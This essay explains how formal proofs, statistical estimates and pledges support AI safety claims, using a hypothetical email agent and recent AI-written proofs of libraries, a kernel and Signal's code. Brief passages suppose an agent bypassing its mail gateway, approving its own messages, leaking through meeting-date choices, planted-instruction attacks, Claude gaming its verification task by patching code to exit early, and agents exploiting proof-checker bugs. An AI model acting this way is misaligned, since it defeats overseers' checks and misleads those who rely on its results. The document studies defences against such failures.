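# Formal guarantees, probability estimates and declared commitments as claims about AI safety

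## What a safety claim says: proof, estimate and commitment

Customers, regulators and the public have to decide how much weight to give AI companies' claims about the safety of their systems, and that depends largely on what supports each claim. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that some part of a system obeys a rule in every case covered by stated assumptions. A probability estimate is a measurement or judgment of how often the system fails. A declared commitment is an announcement of what the developer will do or what standard its system will meet.

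Proofs, estimates and commitments are all in current use as safety claims. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of AI scientists, treats estimates of the likelihood and severity of harm as the basis for decisions to deploy a system. It also notes that companies have committed to making such assessments.

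### An email agent and three claims about it

Suppose a company sells an AI agent for office work. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, here a large language model, plans a task and carries it out in several steps by calling tools. This agent can read files on a customer's server and send email. Its outgoing messages pass through a mail gateway, a small conventional program that holds a list of the customer's own addresses and a log of approvals, and that forwards or blocks each message. The obvious danger is that confidential material ends up outside the customer's organisation. The company makes three claims:

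- "No email leaves for an outside address without recorded approval." The company has proved this of the gateway.
- "Confidential data is sent in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks." The company has estimated this from trial runs.
- "We will withdraw the agent if it fails our leak test." The company has put this on its website.

These three claims are about different things, so they are not stronger and weaker versions of one assurance. The proof is about the gateway, the estimate is about the whole agent working on some population of tasks, and the pledge is about the company.

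### The proof about the gateway

Write $S$ for the gateway program, $E$ for a mathematical description of everything around it, and $\varphi$ for the rule. A trace is the complete sequence of steps in one run. The theorem is then

$$\text{for every trace } t \text{ that } S \text{ can produce in } E,\quad t \text{ satisfies } \varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ requires that whenever a step of $t$ sends message $m$ to an outside address $a$, some earlier step recorded an approval of $m$ for $a$. The precise statement $\varphi$ is the specification, and $E$ is the environment model (people often call it a "world model" when it covers the physical or social world). The language model sits inside $E$, and $E$ lets it do anything at all: hand the gateway any message, at any moment, in any order. So nobody has to understand the neural network in order to prove the rule.

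Alpern and Schneider (1985) note in *Defining Liveness* that proofs of rules like this one rest on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no step can break. Here the condition is that every outside message in the sent log has a matching entry in the approval log. It holds at the start because the sent log is empty. Receiving a message changes neither log, and recording an approval only adds an entry to the approval log. Sending an outside message adds an entry to the sent log, but the code sends the message only after finding the matching approval. No step deletes an approval. The condition therefore holds after any number of steps, in all of the infinitely many possible runs.

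Proofs about real code are much longer. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical proof about a compiled library at roughly 600,000 lines of Rocq, a language for writing formal proofs. No one reads a proof that long. Instead, it is checked by a small program, such as the kernel of Rocq or of the similar language Lean, that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The tools that help to construct proofs are large and may be faulty, but they don't need to be trusted, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof they produce (*Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, 2026). The same is true of proofs written by an AI. In the project that *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes, no human reviewed any proof, and trust depended on the kernel and on the statement of the theorem.

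A verification method is sound if it never declares a system safe when it violates the specification. A sound method may still fail to prove that a system meets the specification when it does, and even a method that rejected every system would be sound. Ordinary testing is unsound because a system can pass every test and still violate the specification on an input that nobody tried.

A checker cannot catch errors in the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. Lim and colleagues list the specification, the environment model, the proof checker, and the compiler, operating system and hardware on which the checker runs. The specification is perhaps the easiest to overlook. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for a branch of cryptography, points out that a vacuous or misstated theorem "passes the kernel while establishing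 nothing". If the environment model for the gateway included the mistaken assumption that the agent writes only to colleagues, the theorem would still be true, and its proof would be very short, because the model would contain no outside email.

If the checker is sound, nothing inside the model can refute the gateway claim. An unapproved email that reaches an outside address therefore suggests that the real installation differs from the model. The agent may have found a web form that sends mail without the gateway, or it may have had write access to the approval log and approved its own message. A mailbox on the "inside" list may also forward everything to someone's private account. In each case the theorem is still true of the model but doesn't apply to the installation. It doesn't provide a weaker guarantee either, because once a bypass is open, the share of unapproved mail could be anything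 from a tiny fraction to all of it.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), which contains Lean proofs of rules for AI agents, explicitly separates the validity of a derivation, which Lean checks, from the further assumptions needed to apply the result to a deployed system. The paper lists these assumptions, and Lean does not check them. One is that the hooks meant to intercept an agent's actions catch all of them. A proof that depends on such an assumption has the form of a contract, in which a component guarantees one thing provided that its surroundings supply another.

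Anyone who has the program, the proof and a checker can repeat the check without trusting the company. Few safety claims allow this. But someone who knows the customer's mail system still has to judge whether the rule is the right one. The gateway claim stays true even if an employee approves every message without reading it. Engineers call the mechanical check "verification" ("did I build the system right?", in the words of *The Singapore Consensus*) and the judgment about the rule "validation" ("did I build the right system?").

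Even the evidence that the running code matches the proved model is often weaker than the word "proved" suggests. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) presents machine-checked rules for software that runs AI agents. Some of the running code comes directly from the proved version. For other parts, the evidence is a test that compared the model with the running system on more than 70,000 randomly generated sequences of instructions and found no disagreement. That is good evidence, but it comes from sampling, so a claim that looks like pure proof depends partly on an estimate. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that systems described that way can still have bugs. The complaint seems fair, since a single claim can depend on many steps.

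### The estimated leak rate

The company's estimate has a different form:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\text{the agent sends confidential data on task } x\right] < \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

$D$ is a distribution that describes which tasks turn up and how often. The probability also accounts for the agent's own randomness, since a language model can respond differently to the same task. This claim goes further than the proof in two ways. It covers the language model's choices, which the proof does not, and it concerns confidential data, which is what the customer cares about, whereas the gateway rule concerns only approvals. But it permits failures. Ninety leaks across a million tasks a year would not be unusual, and one of them might expose the merger plan.

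A single leak does not refute the estimate, because test results can only make it more or less plausible. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the company's claimed limit, still has about a 39% chance of leaking at least once in 10,000 independent tasks. Five leaks in those 10,000 tasks would be much stronger evidence against the estimate, since an agent within the limit has less than a 0.4% chance of leaking five or more times. A clean record can also mislead, since an agent that leaks once in 5,000 tasks, twice the limit, has about an 82% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a leak.

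Checking the figure requires the agent, a sample of tasks that resembles real use, and a reliable way to recognise a leak. A customer has only its own tasks, and outsiders usually have none of these. If the company's reviewers miss half of the leaks, the measured rate will be half the true rate, however large the sample.

The assumption most likely to fail is that tasks in real use follow $D$. Suppose that 1 task in 100 is of a kind missing from the trials, such as one where an attacker has planted instructions in a document the agent reads, and that the agent leaks every time. The overall leak rate is then about 1 in 100, a hundred times the claimed limit. If a share $\delta$ of tasks is new and the rest follow $D$, the leak rate can rise by at most $\delta$, so a small error about the distribution does limited damage. This bound is little help against an attacker, who can raise $\delta$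 by sending the new kind of task as often as he likes. The gateway proof has no comparable bound on the damage if its assumptions are slightly wrong.

People use the word "guarantee" for both worst-case proofs and statistical estimates. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held at the University of Pennsylvania, places worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and confidence intervals together under "formal guarantees". The reason is that statistical estimates often rest on a theorem that a certain calculation yields a confidence bound if the trial tasks are independent draws from $D$. A confidence bound is a limit on the failure rate that is wrong in at most, say, 5% of repetitions of the whole procedure. This theorem is as certain as the theorem about the gateway, but the conclusion about this particular agent is still statistical,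 so keeping "formal guarantee" for the worst-case kind is less confusing.

The workshop's division is useful whatever the labels. Worst-case guarantees hold even in the most extreme circumstances, but they are hard to obtain because the methods scale badly and need assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees suit complex systems better, but they can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the inputs that may fail in practice. Testing gives no formal guarantee, though the participants still judged it crucial for critical systems. Suppose the company's leak test consists of 500 traps that its engineers wrote by hand. The number of traps the agent avoids is useful to know, but it doesn't give a leak rate, because the traps were not sampled from any distribution. The report also has a heading for runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the deployed system. Declared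 commitments do not appear in the scheme, which covers ways of analysing a system.

### The pledge to withdraw

"We will withdraw the agent if it fails our leak test" is a conditional statement about the company's future conduct. It can be true whether the agent is leaky or flawless, and if nobody ever tests the agent, the company cannot break the commitment because its condition is never met. Its content therefore depends almost entirely on details it leaves out: what the test contains, who runs it and how often, what counts as failing, and whether "withdraw" covers copies already running on customers' machines. A commitment that relies on a measurement is no better than that measurement. *The Singapore Consensus* observes that when commitments specify a threshold, they often do so in terms of measurable indicators, such as the results of model evaluations.

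The company would break the pledge if the agent failed the test and stayed on sale. Outsiders can see whether the agent is on sale, but they learn of a failed test only if the company publishes its results or someone else discloses them. Until a failure occurs, there is nothing to check except the pledge's wording. The pledge can affect the agent only if people act on it, so if an assumption behind it is false (the test misses most leaks, or the company finds that withdrawal would cost too much), the agent goes on behaving as it did before.

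The pledge still has value because it covers what happens after something goes wrong, which the gateway proof and the leak rate do not address. Developers also cite commitments as part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists also use "safety" in a technical sense that is independent of the distinction between proof, estimate and commitment. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two kinds of property that a program's author has to prove. A safety property holds if something bad never happens, and a liveness property holds if something good eventually happens. The bad thing need not be harmful in the everyday sense. For example, it could be serving customers out of turn when the rule is first come, first served.

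Alpern and Schneider defined the distinction precisely. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property $P$ as a set of executions. $P$ is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite opening part with no continuation in $P$. It is a liveness property if every finite opening part has at least one continuation in $P$. The gateway rule is a safety property because once an unapproved message goes out, the record up to that point proves the violation, and a later approval cannot undo it. "Every approved email is eventually delivered" is a liveness property because an email that has not arrived after a month may still arrive.

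Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so it is worth asking which half a proved rule leaves out. A gateway that blocks all mail satisfies the company's rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, makes the general point that forbidding additional executions never violates a safety property, so even a system forbidden to do anything passes. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop worried that designing for exaggerated worst cases could produce systems so cautious that they end up less safe. For example, staff whose emails never arrive will start using their private accounts.

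Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a program step by step and halts it before a violation can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. One of his examples fits the email agent. The monitor starts in the state "no file read yet" and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. From then on, it blocks every attempt to send a message. This rule doesn't require a definition of "confidential", but it would make the agent useless for most office work.

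Confidentiality itself is harder to capture, because information flows from a file to a message only if a different file would have led to a different message. An agent could, for example, propose a meeting on Tuesday if the merger file exists and on Wednesday if it does not. Each email looks innocent, and the leak shows up only when possible runs are compared. A monitor that looks at one run at a time cannot enforce a rule that forbids only such leaks, though it can enforce a stricter rule, like the ban on sending after reading. Reviewers who count leaks by reading emails one by one would also miss this leak, so it isn't included in the company's figure of 1 in 10,000.

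Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. In Schneider's example of availability, "no user is denied the resource forever" is not a safety property, since any wait so far might still end, but "no user waits longer than a fixed maximum" is one, because it is violated as soon as a wait exceeds the maximum. The company's pledge has the same defect as the first rule, because it gives no date. Six months after a failed test, with the agent still on sale, the company can answer that the withdrawal is coming, and nothing on record so far contradicts it. If the pledge said "within 14 days of a failed test", an agent still on sale on day 15 would show that the company had broken it.

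## Machine-checked proofs about software

The email gateway is a small, imaginary example, but in the autumn of 2026 three teams published proofs about real programs. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem worked on open-source libraries, two researchers at MIT worked on an operating system kernel, and Google DeepMind worked on the code that encrypts Signal messages. AI agents wrote the proofs in all three projects, but the theorems are about conventional code and don't cover what an AI model will say or do. AI systems run on code of this kind, and a flaw in it can expose them to attackers.

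### From a fuzz test to a theorem

OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and Theorem, starts from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether it crashes. A library is a collection of functions for other programs to call, so it can't run alone. Its developers write a harness, a small program that receives a block of bytes and passes it to the library through a fixed series of calls. One of the libraries in OSS-Verify is cJSON, about 4,000 lines of code for reading and writing the JSON data format.

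Lim and colleagues describe how the pipeline turns such a test into a theorem. A compiler combines the library and its harness into an executable file for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. The file is static, meaning that it loads no other code when it runs. It also contains sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't or does something that the C language leaves undefined. Such an error might otherwise corrupt some data while the program carries on. Because the sanitizers turn it into a crash, a proof that the program never crashes also rules out these errors.

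The behaviour of the program now depends only on the bytes of this one file and on its surroundings. For the surroundings, the pipeline uses Theorem's mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of the way Linux runs a program. It then generates the specification mechanically, so nobody writes any part of it by hand. If $B$ is the executable file and $E$ is the set of environments that the model allows, the specification is

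$$\text{for every input } x \text{ smaller than 64 MB and every } e \in E,\quad B \text{ run on } x \text{ in } e \text{ exits normally.}$$

$E$ includes every response that the modelled Linux can give to the program's requests, and every way of laying out the program in memory. "Exits normally" rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (conditions that the programmer wrote into the code as checks). It also requires the program to finish, so the theorem combines a safety property with a liveness property. Anthropic and Theorem could raise the 64 MB limit, but they would have to regenerate the specification and redo the proof.

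Some theorems cover more than the absence of crashes because their harnesses test for more. A harness for a compression library may compress its input, decompress the result and assert that the output matches the original input. Proving that this assertion never fails shows that compression loses no data for any input below the limit.

A Claude agent then writes a proof in Rocq, and the Rocq kernel accepts or rejects it. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, a proof usually takes 600,000 lines for a file of about 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. The fixed harness makes the proof easier because each run starts with the library in a fresh state and makes the same calls in the same order. The proof therefore doesn't have to cover every state that other programs might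 leave the library in.

Sometimes a bug in the library makes the theorem false, so no proof exists. Claude then patches the library, the pipeline generates a specification for the patched file, and Claude proves the new specification. Claude could easily cheat by making the program quit immediately, so that it never crashes. Lim and colleagues report several measures against this: the scoring penalises patches, Claude earns extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and the project logs and audits every patch. The final theorem applies only to the patched code, so people who run the old version get no guarantee until they update.

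### What OSS-Verify proved and found

The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points (one per harness) in 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of which Anthropic says had gone undetected for years. One of the bugs, in the XML-reading library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a buffer, which means that data is written past the end of the memory set aside for it. Attackers can often exploit an overflow to take over a program.

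Bugs remained in these libraries despite extensive fuzzing because a fuzzer tests particular inputs and can miss the rare ones that cause a crash. Suppose that a program crashes only if eight particular bytes of its input have one particular value. A random input has a 1 in $2^{64}$ chance of triggering the crash, so a computer running a million random tests per second would need more than 500,000 years on average to find it. Real fuzzers do much better because they keep inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary those. But they are unlikely to reach inputs of tens of megabytes, which some of the bugs that Claude found require. A proof treats the input as an unknown, so it covers every possible value, including the rare one that causes the crash.

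Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and OpenNET put the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, while Keles puts it at a billion. The smaller figure is more plausible because 239 proofs of the typical length, 600,000 lines, would total about 143 million lines. A total of a billion would require an average of more than four million lines per proof.

Outsiders can recheck part of this work. Anthropic is publishing proofs for targets that needed no changes to the code, specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, and previously unreleased trusted components. When Lim and colleagues wrote their paper, 32 libraries had public proofs. For the other libraries, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's statement that the kernel accepted the proofs.

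The theorems are also limited to a setup that few users of these libraries have. The model covers static, single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget, running on RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's remark that most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically, which means part of the code loads only when the program starts. A bug in a library's source code usually shows up on every processor, so the patches usually help these users too. The guarantee doesn't carry over, because a laptop runs a different file from the one the theorem covers.

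### An operating system kernel

OSS-Verify treats Linux as part of the environment and assumes that it works. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, first released in September 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved properties of a kernel, the part of an operating system that divides the processor, memory and disk among programs. Their kernel, xv6, is a small Unix-like system for teaching that was not designed with verification in mind.

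Their main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a listed set of errors, such as running out of memory. This guarantee is modest, but it would be false if almost any part of the kernel were broken, because the kernel has to start up, set up memory for each program, load the shell, read the keyboard and send the right characters back. The theorem also covers several other commands, combinations of them, and files that persist when the power goes off. If a user saves the word "again" to a file and restarts the machine, the search command must find that word in the file.

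The proof is difficult because many things happen at once. The model has eight processor cores and devices that read and write memory on their own, and the power can fail at any moment. Each step of the model is smaller than a single instruction, so one core may be halfway through looking up where a program's data is in memory when another core changes the table the first core is using. Events can happen in far too many different orders to check one by one.

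Kaashoek and Zeldovich use concurrent separation logic, which tracks ownership of each piece of memory. While one core owns a piece, no other core may change it, so the proof can go through the owner's instructions in order, as if that core were running alone. When the core releases a lock, ownership can pass to the next core that takes the lock. A general theorem then converts these arguments about single cores into a statement about the whole machine.

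The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which compile to 8,725 instructions. The proof, which also covers the shell and the other user programs, is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The project took 102 days, including building the framework. Claude agents wrote the proofs, but the two researchers had to lay out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate steps. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

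The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash it. It also exposed a bug in the RISC-V model, in a part that Kaashoek and Zeldovich had taken from RISC-V International, the body that maintains the processor standard. That source is about as authoritative as any. A proof that depended on the faulty part would have been valid, but for a slightly different processor.

The theorem is only a safety property, so a system that printed nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it produces output, but they did not prove that it does. They also don't prove non-interference, the property that one program cannot leak data to another or observe another's data, so the confidentiality problem from the email example remains. The memory model allows cores to read out-of-date values and reorder reads, but it makes their writes take effect in order.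 The theorem doesn't apply to processors that reorder more than this, which the RISC-V standard permits.

One part of the theorem applies fairly directly to AI agents. A user of xv6 can run an unverified program in a sandbox, a restricted mode that limits what the program may do. The kernel stays intact, and the program cannot modify any files except those already open to it when it starts. The proof assumes nothing about the program, just as the gateway proof assumed nothing about the language model, so an AI agent could have written the program. The program can still print anything on the screen, and because the theorem does not include non-interference, it does not rule out the program learning things it shouldn't.

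### The code that encrypts Signal messages

A program can run without crashing and still give away secrets. The messaging app Signal depends on a protocol, a set of rules by which two phones agree on secret keys and keep replacing them. Researchers had already proved security guarantees about the designs of such protocols. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the first proofs that connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation, the libsignal library. AlphaProof Code is Google DeepMind's system of AI agents for this work.

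One agent writes specifications in Lean under human guidance, and people approve them. Other agents then search for proofs without supervision, and Lean's kernel checks the results. As in OSS-Verify, the theorems are about compiled code, but here the code is for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design common in phones.

The proofs cover the handshake, in which two phones first agree on keys, and the later steps that keep changing those keys. They show that the handshake keeps its keys secret and that each side can tell who it is talking to. They also establish forward secrecy (someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (the conversation becomes secret again some time after a theft).

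*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the code. According to the technical report, the proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rely on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model. The summary of the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a smaller figure, "over three million lines", but the amount of trusted text matters more for judging the result.

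DeepMind also took an isolated copy of the code and put back two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. The experiment tests the specification as well as the agents, because a specification that was too weak would have allowed a proof that the faulty copy was secure. But two known bugs are a small sample, and the result can't show whether the specification would catch a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of.

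The theorems don't cover everything a Signal user relies on. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proved file is a harness for sessions and messages between two people, not all of libsignal. It therefore excludes group conversations and the app that displays the messages. Malicious software on the phone could read messages off the screen without making any theorem about the protocol false.

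The proofs also assume that the cryptography holds, so they show only that the messages are secret if it does. Chaudhuri and colleagues give symbolic and computational proofs separately. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect, so an attacker without the key can learn nothing from an encrypted message, however much computing power he has. In a computational proof, the attacker can use computation to attack the encryption, and the proof shows that he could break the protocol only by breaking one of its cryptographic building blocks, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

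A proof checker cannot verify that the cryptography is secure. That security depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, which cryptographers believe because many capable people have tried and failed to solve them quickly. This is good evidence, but it's a judgment from experience and can change. If someone found a fast method for one of the problems behind Signal's handshake, Lean would still accept all 6.5 million lines, because the theorem does not claim that the problem is hard. The practical guarantee would immediately weaken or disappear, depending on how good the method was. Someone therefore has to monitor whether the problems are still believed to be hard for as long as the software is in use.

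### How the trusted computing base can fail

A specification fails when a bad program can satisfy it. The blog post *log who watches the watchers* discusses a compression program with a proof in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. This is useful, but two functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem also covers only files produced by the program's own compressor, while an attacker would send a file made in some other way. The post's writer also had a Claude agent fuzz the program more than 105 million times.

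OSS-Verify's pipeline generates the specification, which rules out mistakes from writing it by hand. But the specification has the same limits as the harness. Lim and colleagues found that the harnesses for 29 of the libraries call an average of 22% of each library's functions, so a library can still have faults even if its harness is proved.

The RISC-V environment model failed because it was wrong about the machine, but an accurate model can also fail if the user has a different machine. Leip's account of a proof for x86 processors shows how narrow a model may need to be. The proof, from the security firm Zellic and its partner V12, covers a program's run under Linux from start to exit. The program uses glibc, the usual Linux library of basic C functions, which picks different machine code for different processors. On the processor in the proof, glibc's routine for comparing two pieces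 of text has 316 instructions, compared with 14 in a simpler library on RISC-V. On another x86 processor, glibc may pick a routine that the proof doesn't cover, so the theorem assumes one specific processor. It also assumes, among other things, that Linux never refuses certain requests for memory and that nothing from outside interferes with the program.

Tools that translate between formal languages are also part of the trusted computing base if the theorem uses their output. The RISC-V model that Kaashoek and Zeldovich used is written in a language called Sail, and a program translates it into Rocq or Lean. They found a bug in the translation to Lean. Such a bug is hard to catch because the original model may be correct and the proof valid, even though the theorem is about a different model.

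If the proof checker's kernel has a bug, it may accept an invalid proof, and in the worst case someone could use the bug to "prove" anything. This used to be a remote worry, since human mathematicians have little reason to look for such a bug. But an AI agent rewarded for proofs the checker accepts may find one by trial and error. Keles reports that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind, and that a separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate them. Another defence is to use two checkers. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved their whole development from Rocq to Lean, and the same bug is unlikely to be in both kernels. Using two checkers doesn't protect against errors in the specification or the processor model, since both versions would contain them.

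A fault in the computer or software that runs the checker is probably the least serious concern, because anyone can repeat the check on a different machine.

### Cheap proofs and hard specifications

For most of the field's history, the main obstacle was the amount of work needed to write proofs. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Lim and colleagues report that it took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that as of 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and its proof had 200,000 lines, so each line of code needed 23 lines of proof and half a day of an expert's time. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could do such work. For most software, a proof would cost more than the bugs, and the developer would have to pay for it, whereas users bear the cost of the bugs.

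Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would change this calculation. Language models make things up, which is a serious drawback in most uses, but a proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. He also expected AI to increase demand for proofs, because people would rather have a proof that AI-written code is correct than read all of it themselves.

The prediction about labor has held up well. If the two people who worked on the xv6 proof did so full time for all 102 days, they spent about 15 minutes on each line of the kernel, compared with half a day per line for seL4. The comparison is rough, because the theorems are different and the xv6 figure includes building the framework, but no reasonable correction would close the gap. The work isn't yet automatic, though. The xv6 project needed two experts to design it, and DeepMind's specifications needed human guidance.

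Keles is also optimistic about formal verification, but he trusts a bug report more than a proof. A bug report is a claim that at least one bad input exists, which anyone can confirm by trying the input, whereas a proof covers all inputs and depends on a trusted computing base that is hard for a person to check. He says that proving things about compiled code helps because it removes the compiler and the programming language from the trusted base. What remains is still large, since it includes models of the processor and Linux.

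Keles adds that the effort that proofs required used to protect readers. When a team had spent years on seL4, people could assume that the theorem was worth proving, because the researchers' reputations depended on it and other experts had checked the work. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of software tenfold and the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, and reviewers can't keep up. He proposes that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved about it.

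Kleppmann anticipated part of this, writing that the challenge would move to defining the specification correctly and that this would still take expertise. He and Keles disagree about how much of a problem is left. Kleppmann thinks writing a specification is vastly easier than writing a proof, and that AI can help by translating between formal and ordinary language, with a manageable risk that something gets lost.

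The Signal work partly supports both of them. Its trusted part is about 0.4% as long as its proofs, which is the kind of reduction Kleppmann had in mind. But at 26,000 lines, the trusted part is still almost four times as long as the xv6 kernel, and very few of the people who hear that Signal's code "has been verified" will ever read it. Leip gives a reason to expect improvement. The checker and the processor model only have to be built once, and many proofs can share them, so each new program needs only its own, much shorter statement. Each project that uses the same model is also another chance to find mistakes in it, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did.

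Sharing doesn't help with the statement about the particular program, and how hard that is to write depends on the program. "It never crashes" is the same for every library, so a machine could generate it 239 times. "A stolen key doesn't expose earlier messages" took cryptographers considerable effort to define. Keles doubts that a single definition of correctness exists for software closer to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. There are guidelines for designing a good seat, and people have preferences about it, but there's no formula that someone could prove a seat satisfies.

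## Proofs about neural networks

Like xv6 and libsignal, a neural network is a program, and its structure is simple. In each layer, it multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to each sum. For their kernel proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich could explain why the kernel works. No designer can do this for a neural network, because training sets the weights automatically, so a proof about a network has to come from calculating with the weights.

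Write $f$ for the network, $X$ for a set of inputs and $Y$ for a set of acceptable outputs. The verification problem is to prove that

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad f(x) \in Y,$$

or to find an input that violates this. In the most common case, called local robustness, $X$ contains every image that differs from one particular photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. If the photograph shows a stop sign, $Y$ contains the outputs that give "stop sign" the highest score.

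### Bounds for a small network

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Consider a network with two inputs and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2),\qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

Suppose that $x_1$ lies in $[0.9, 1.1]$ and $x_2$ in $[-0.1, 0.1]$, and that the property to prove is $y \le 0.3$.

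Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a range for each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it. The value of $x_1 - x_2$ is at least $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ and at most $1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2$, and $x_1 + x_2$ has the same range. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie in $[0.8, 1.2]$. Their difference $y$ therefore lies in $[-0.4, 0.4]$. Since 0.4 is more than 0.3, the method fails to prove the property.

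The property is true, though. Both ReLUs receive positive inputs and pass them through unchanged, so $y = (x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2) = -2x_2$, and the true range is $[-0.2, 0.2]$. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as unrelated. Reaching $y = 0.4$ would require $x_1 = 1.1$ for $h_1$ and $x_1 = 0.9$ for $h_2$ at the same time. The method is sound because the true range always lies inside the calculated one, but the calculated range can be too wide to be useful, and the excess tends to grow with each layer.

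Linear relaxation avoids some of this loss by bounding each quantity with linear formulas in the inputs instead of two fixed numbers. In this example the formulas are exact, $x_1$ cancels, and the method finds the true range. Case splitting also works. If a tool cuts the range of $x_1$ at 1.0 and computes intervals for each half, it gets $y \le 0.3$ in both.

The example is easy because neither ReLU ever receives a negative number. Move $x_1$ to $[0, 0.2]$, and each ReLU now receives a number between $-0.1$ and $0.3$, so it may be on or off. The true maximum of $y$ is still 0.2, and intervals give 0.3. A linear relaxation has to replace the bent graph of ReLU with straight lines above and below it:

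$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; 0.75z + 0.075,\qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Any slope $\lambda$ in that range gives a valid lower line, but some slopes give tighter bounds on $y$. Using the upper line for $h_1$ and the lower line for $h_2$, a slope of 1 gives $y \le 0.25$, and the best slope, 0.75, gives $y \le 0.225$. No choice of lines proves $y \le 0.2$, but splitting on the first ReLU does. If it is off, $h_1 = 0$ and $y$ can't be positive. If it is on, $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$ exactly, and the lower line with slope 1 gives $y \le -2x_2 \le 0.2$.

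Propagating intervals takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and linear relaxation takes somewhat more. Splitting takes the most, because $n$ undecided ReLUs can produce up to $2^n$ cases. Good tools therefore combine the methods in a procedure called branch and bound. They compute linear bounds, split only where the bounds are too loose, and drop a case as soon as its bounds prove the property.

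### The aircraft-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the field's best-known test case, a set of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which was large for certified flight hardware. Forty-five networks totalling less than 3 MB could replace the table. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which describe the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

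Trying both states of every ReLU would mean $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. The Reluplex algorithm starts by letting ReLUs break their own rule. It finds values that satisfy all the linear equations, then repairs the broken ReLUs one at a time, and splits on a ReLU only after it has had to repair it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the others. Some of their results were:

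| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the 41 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first version) | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
| With a nearby intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
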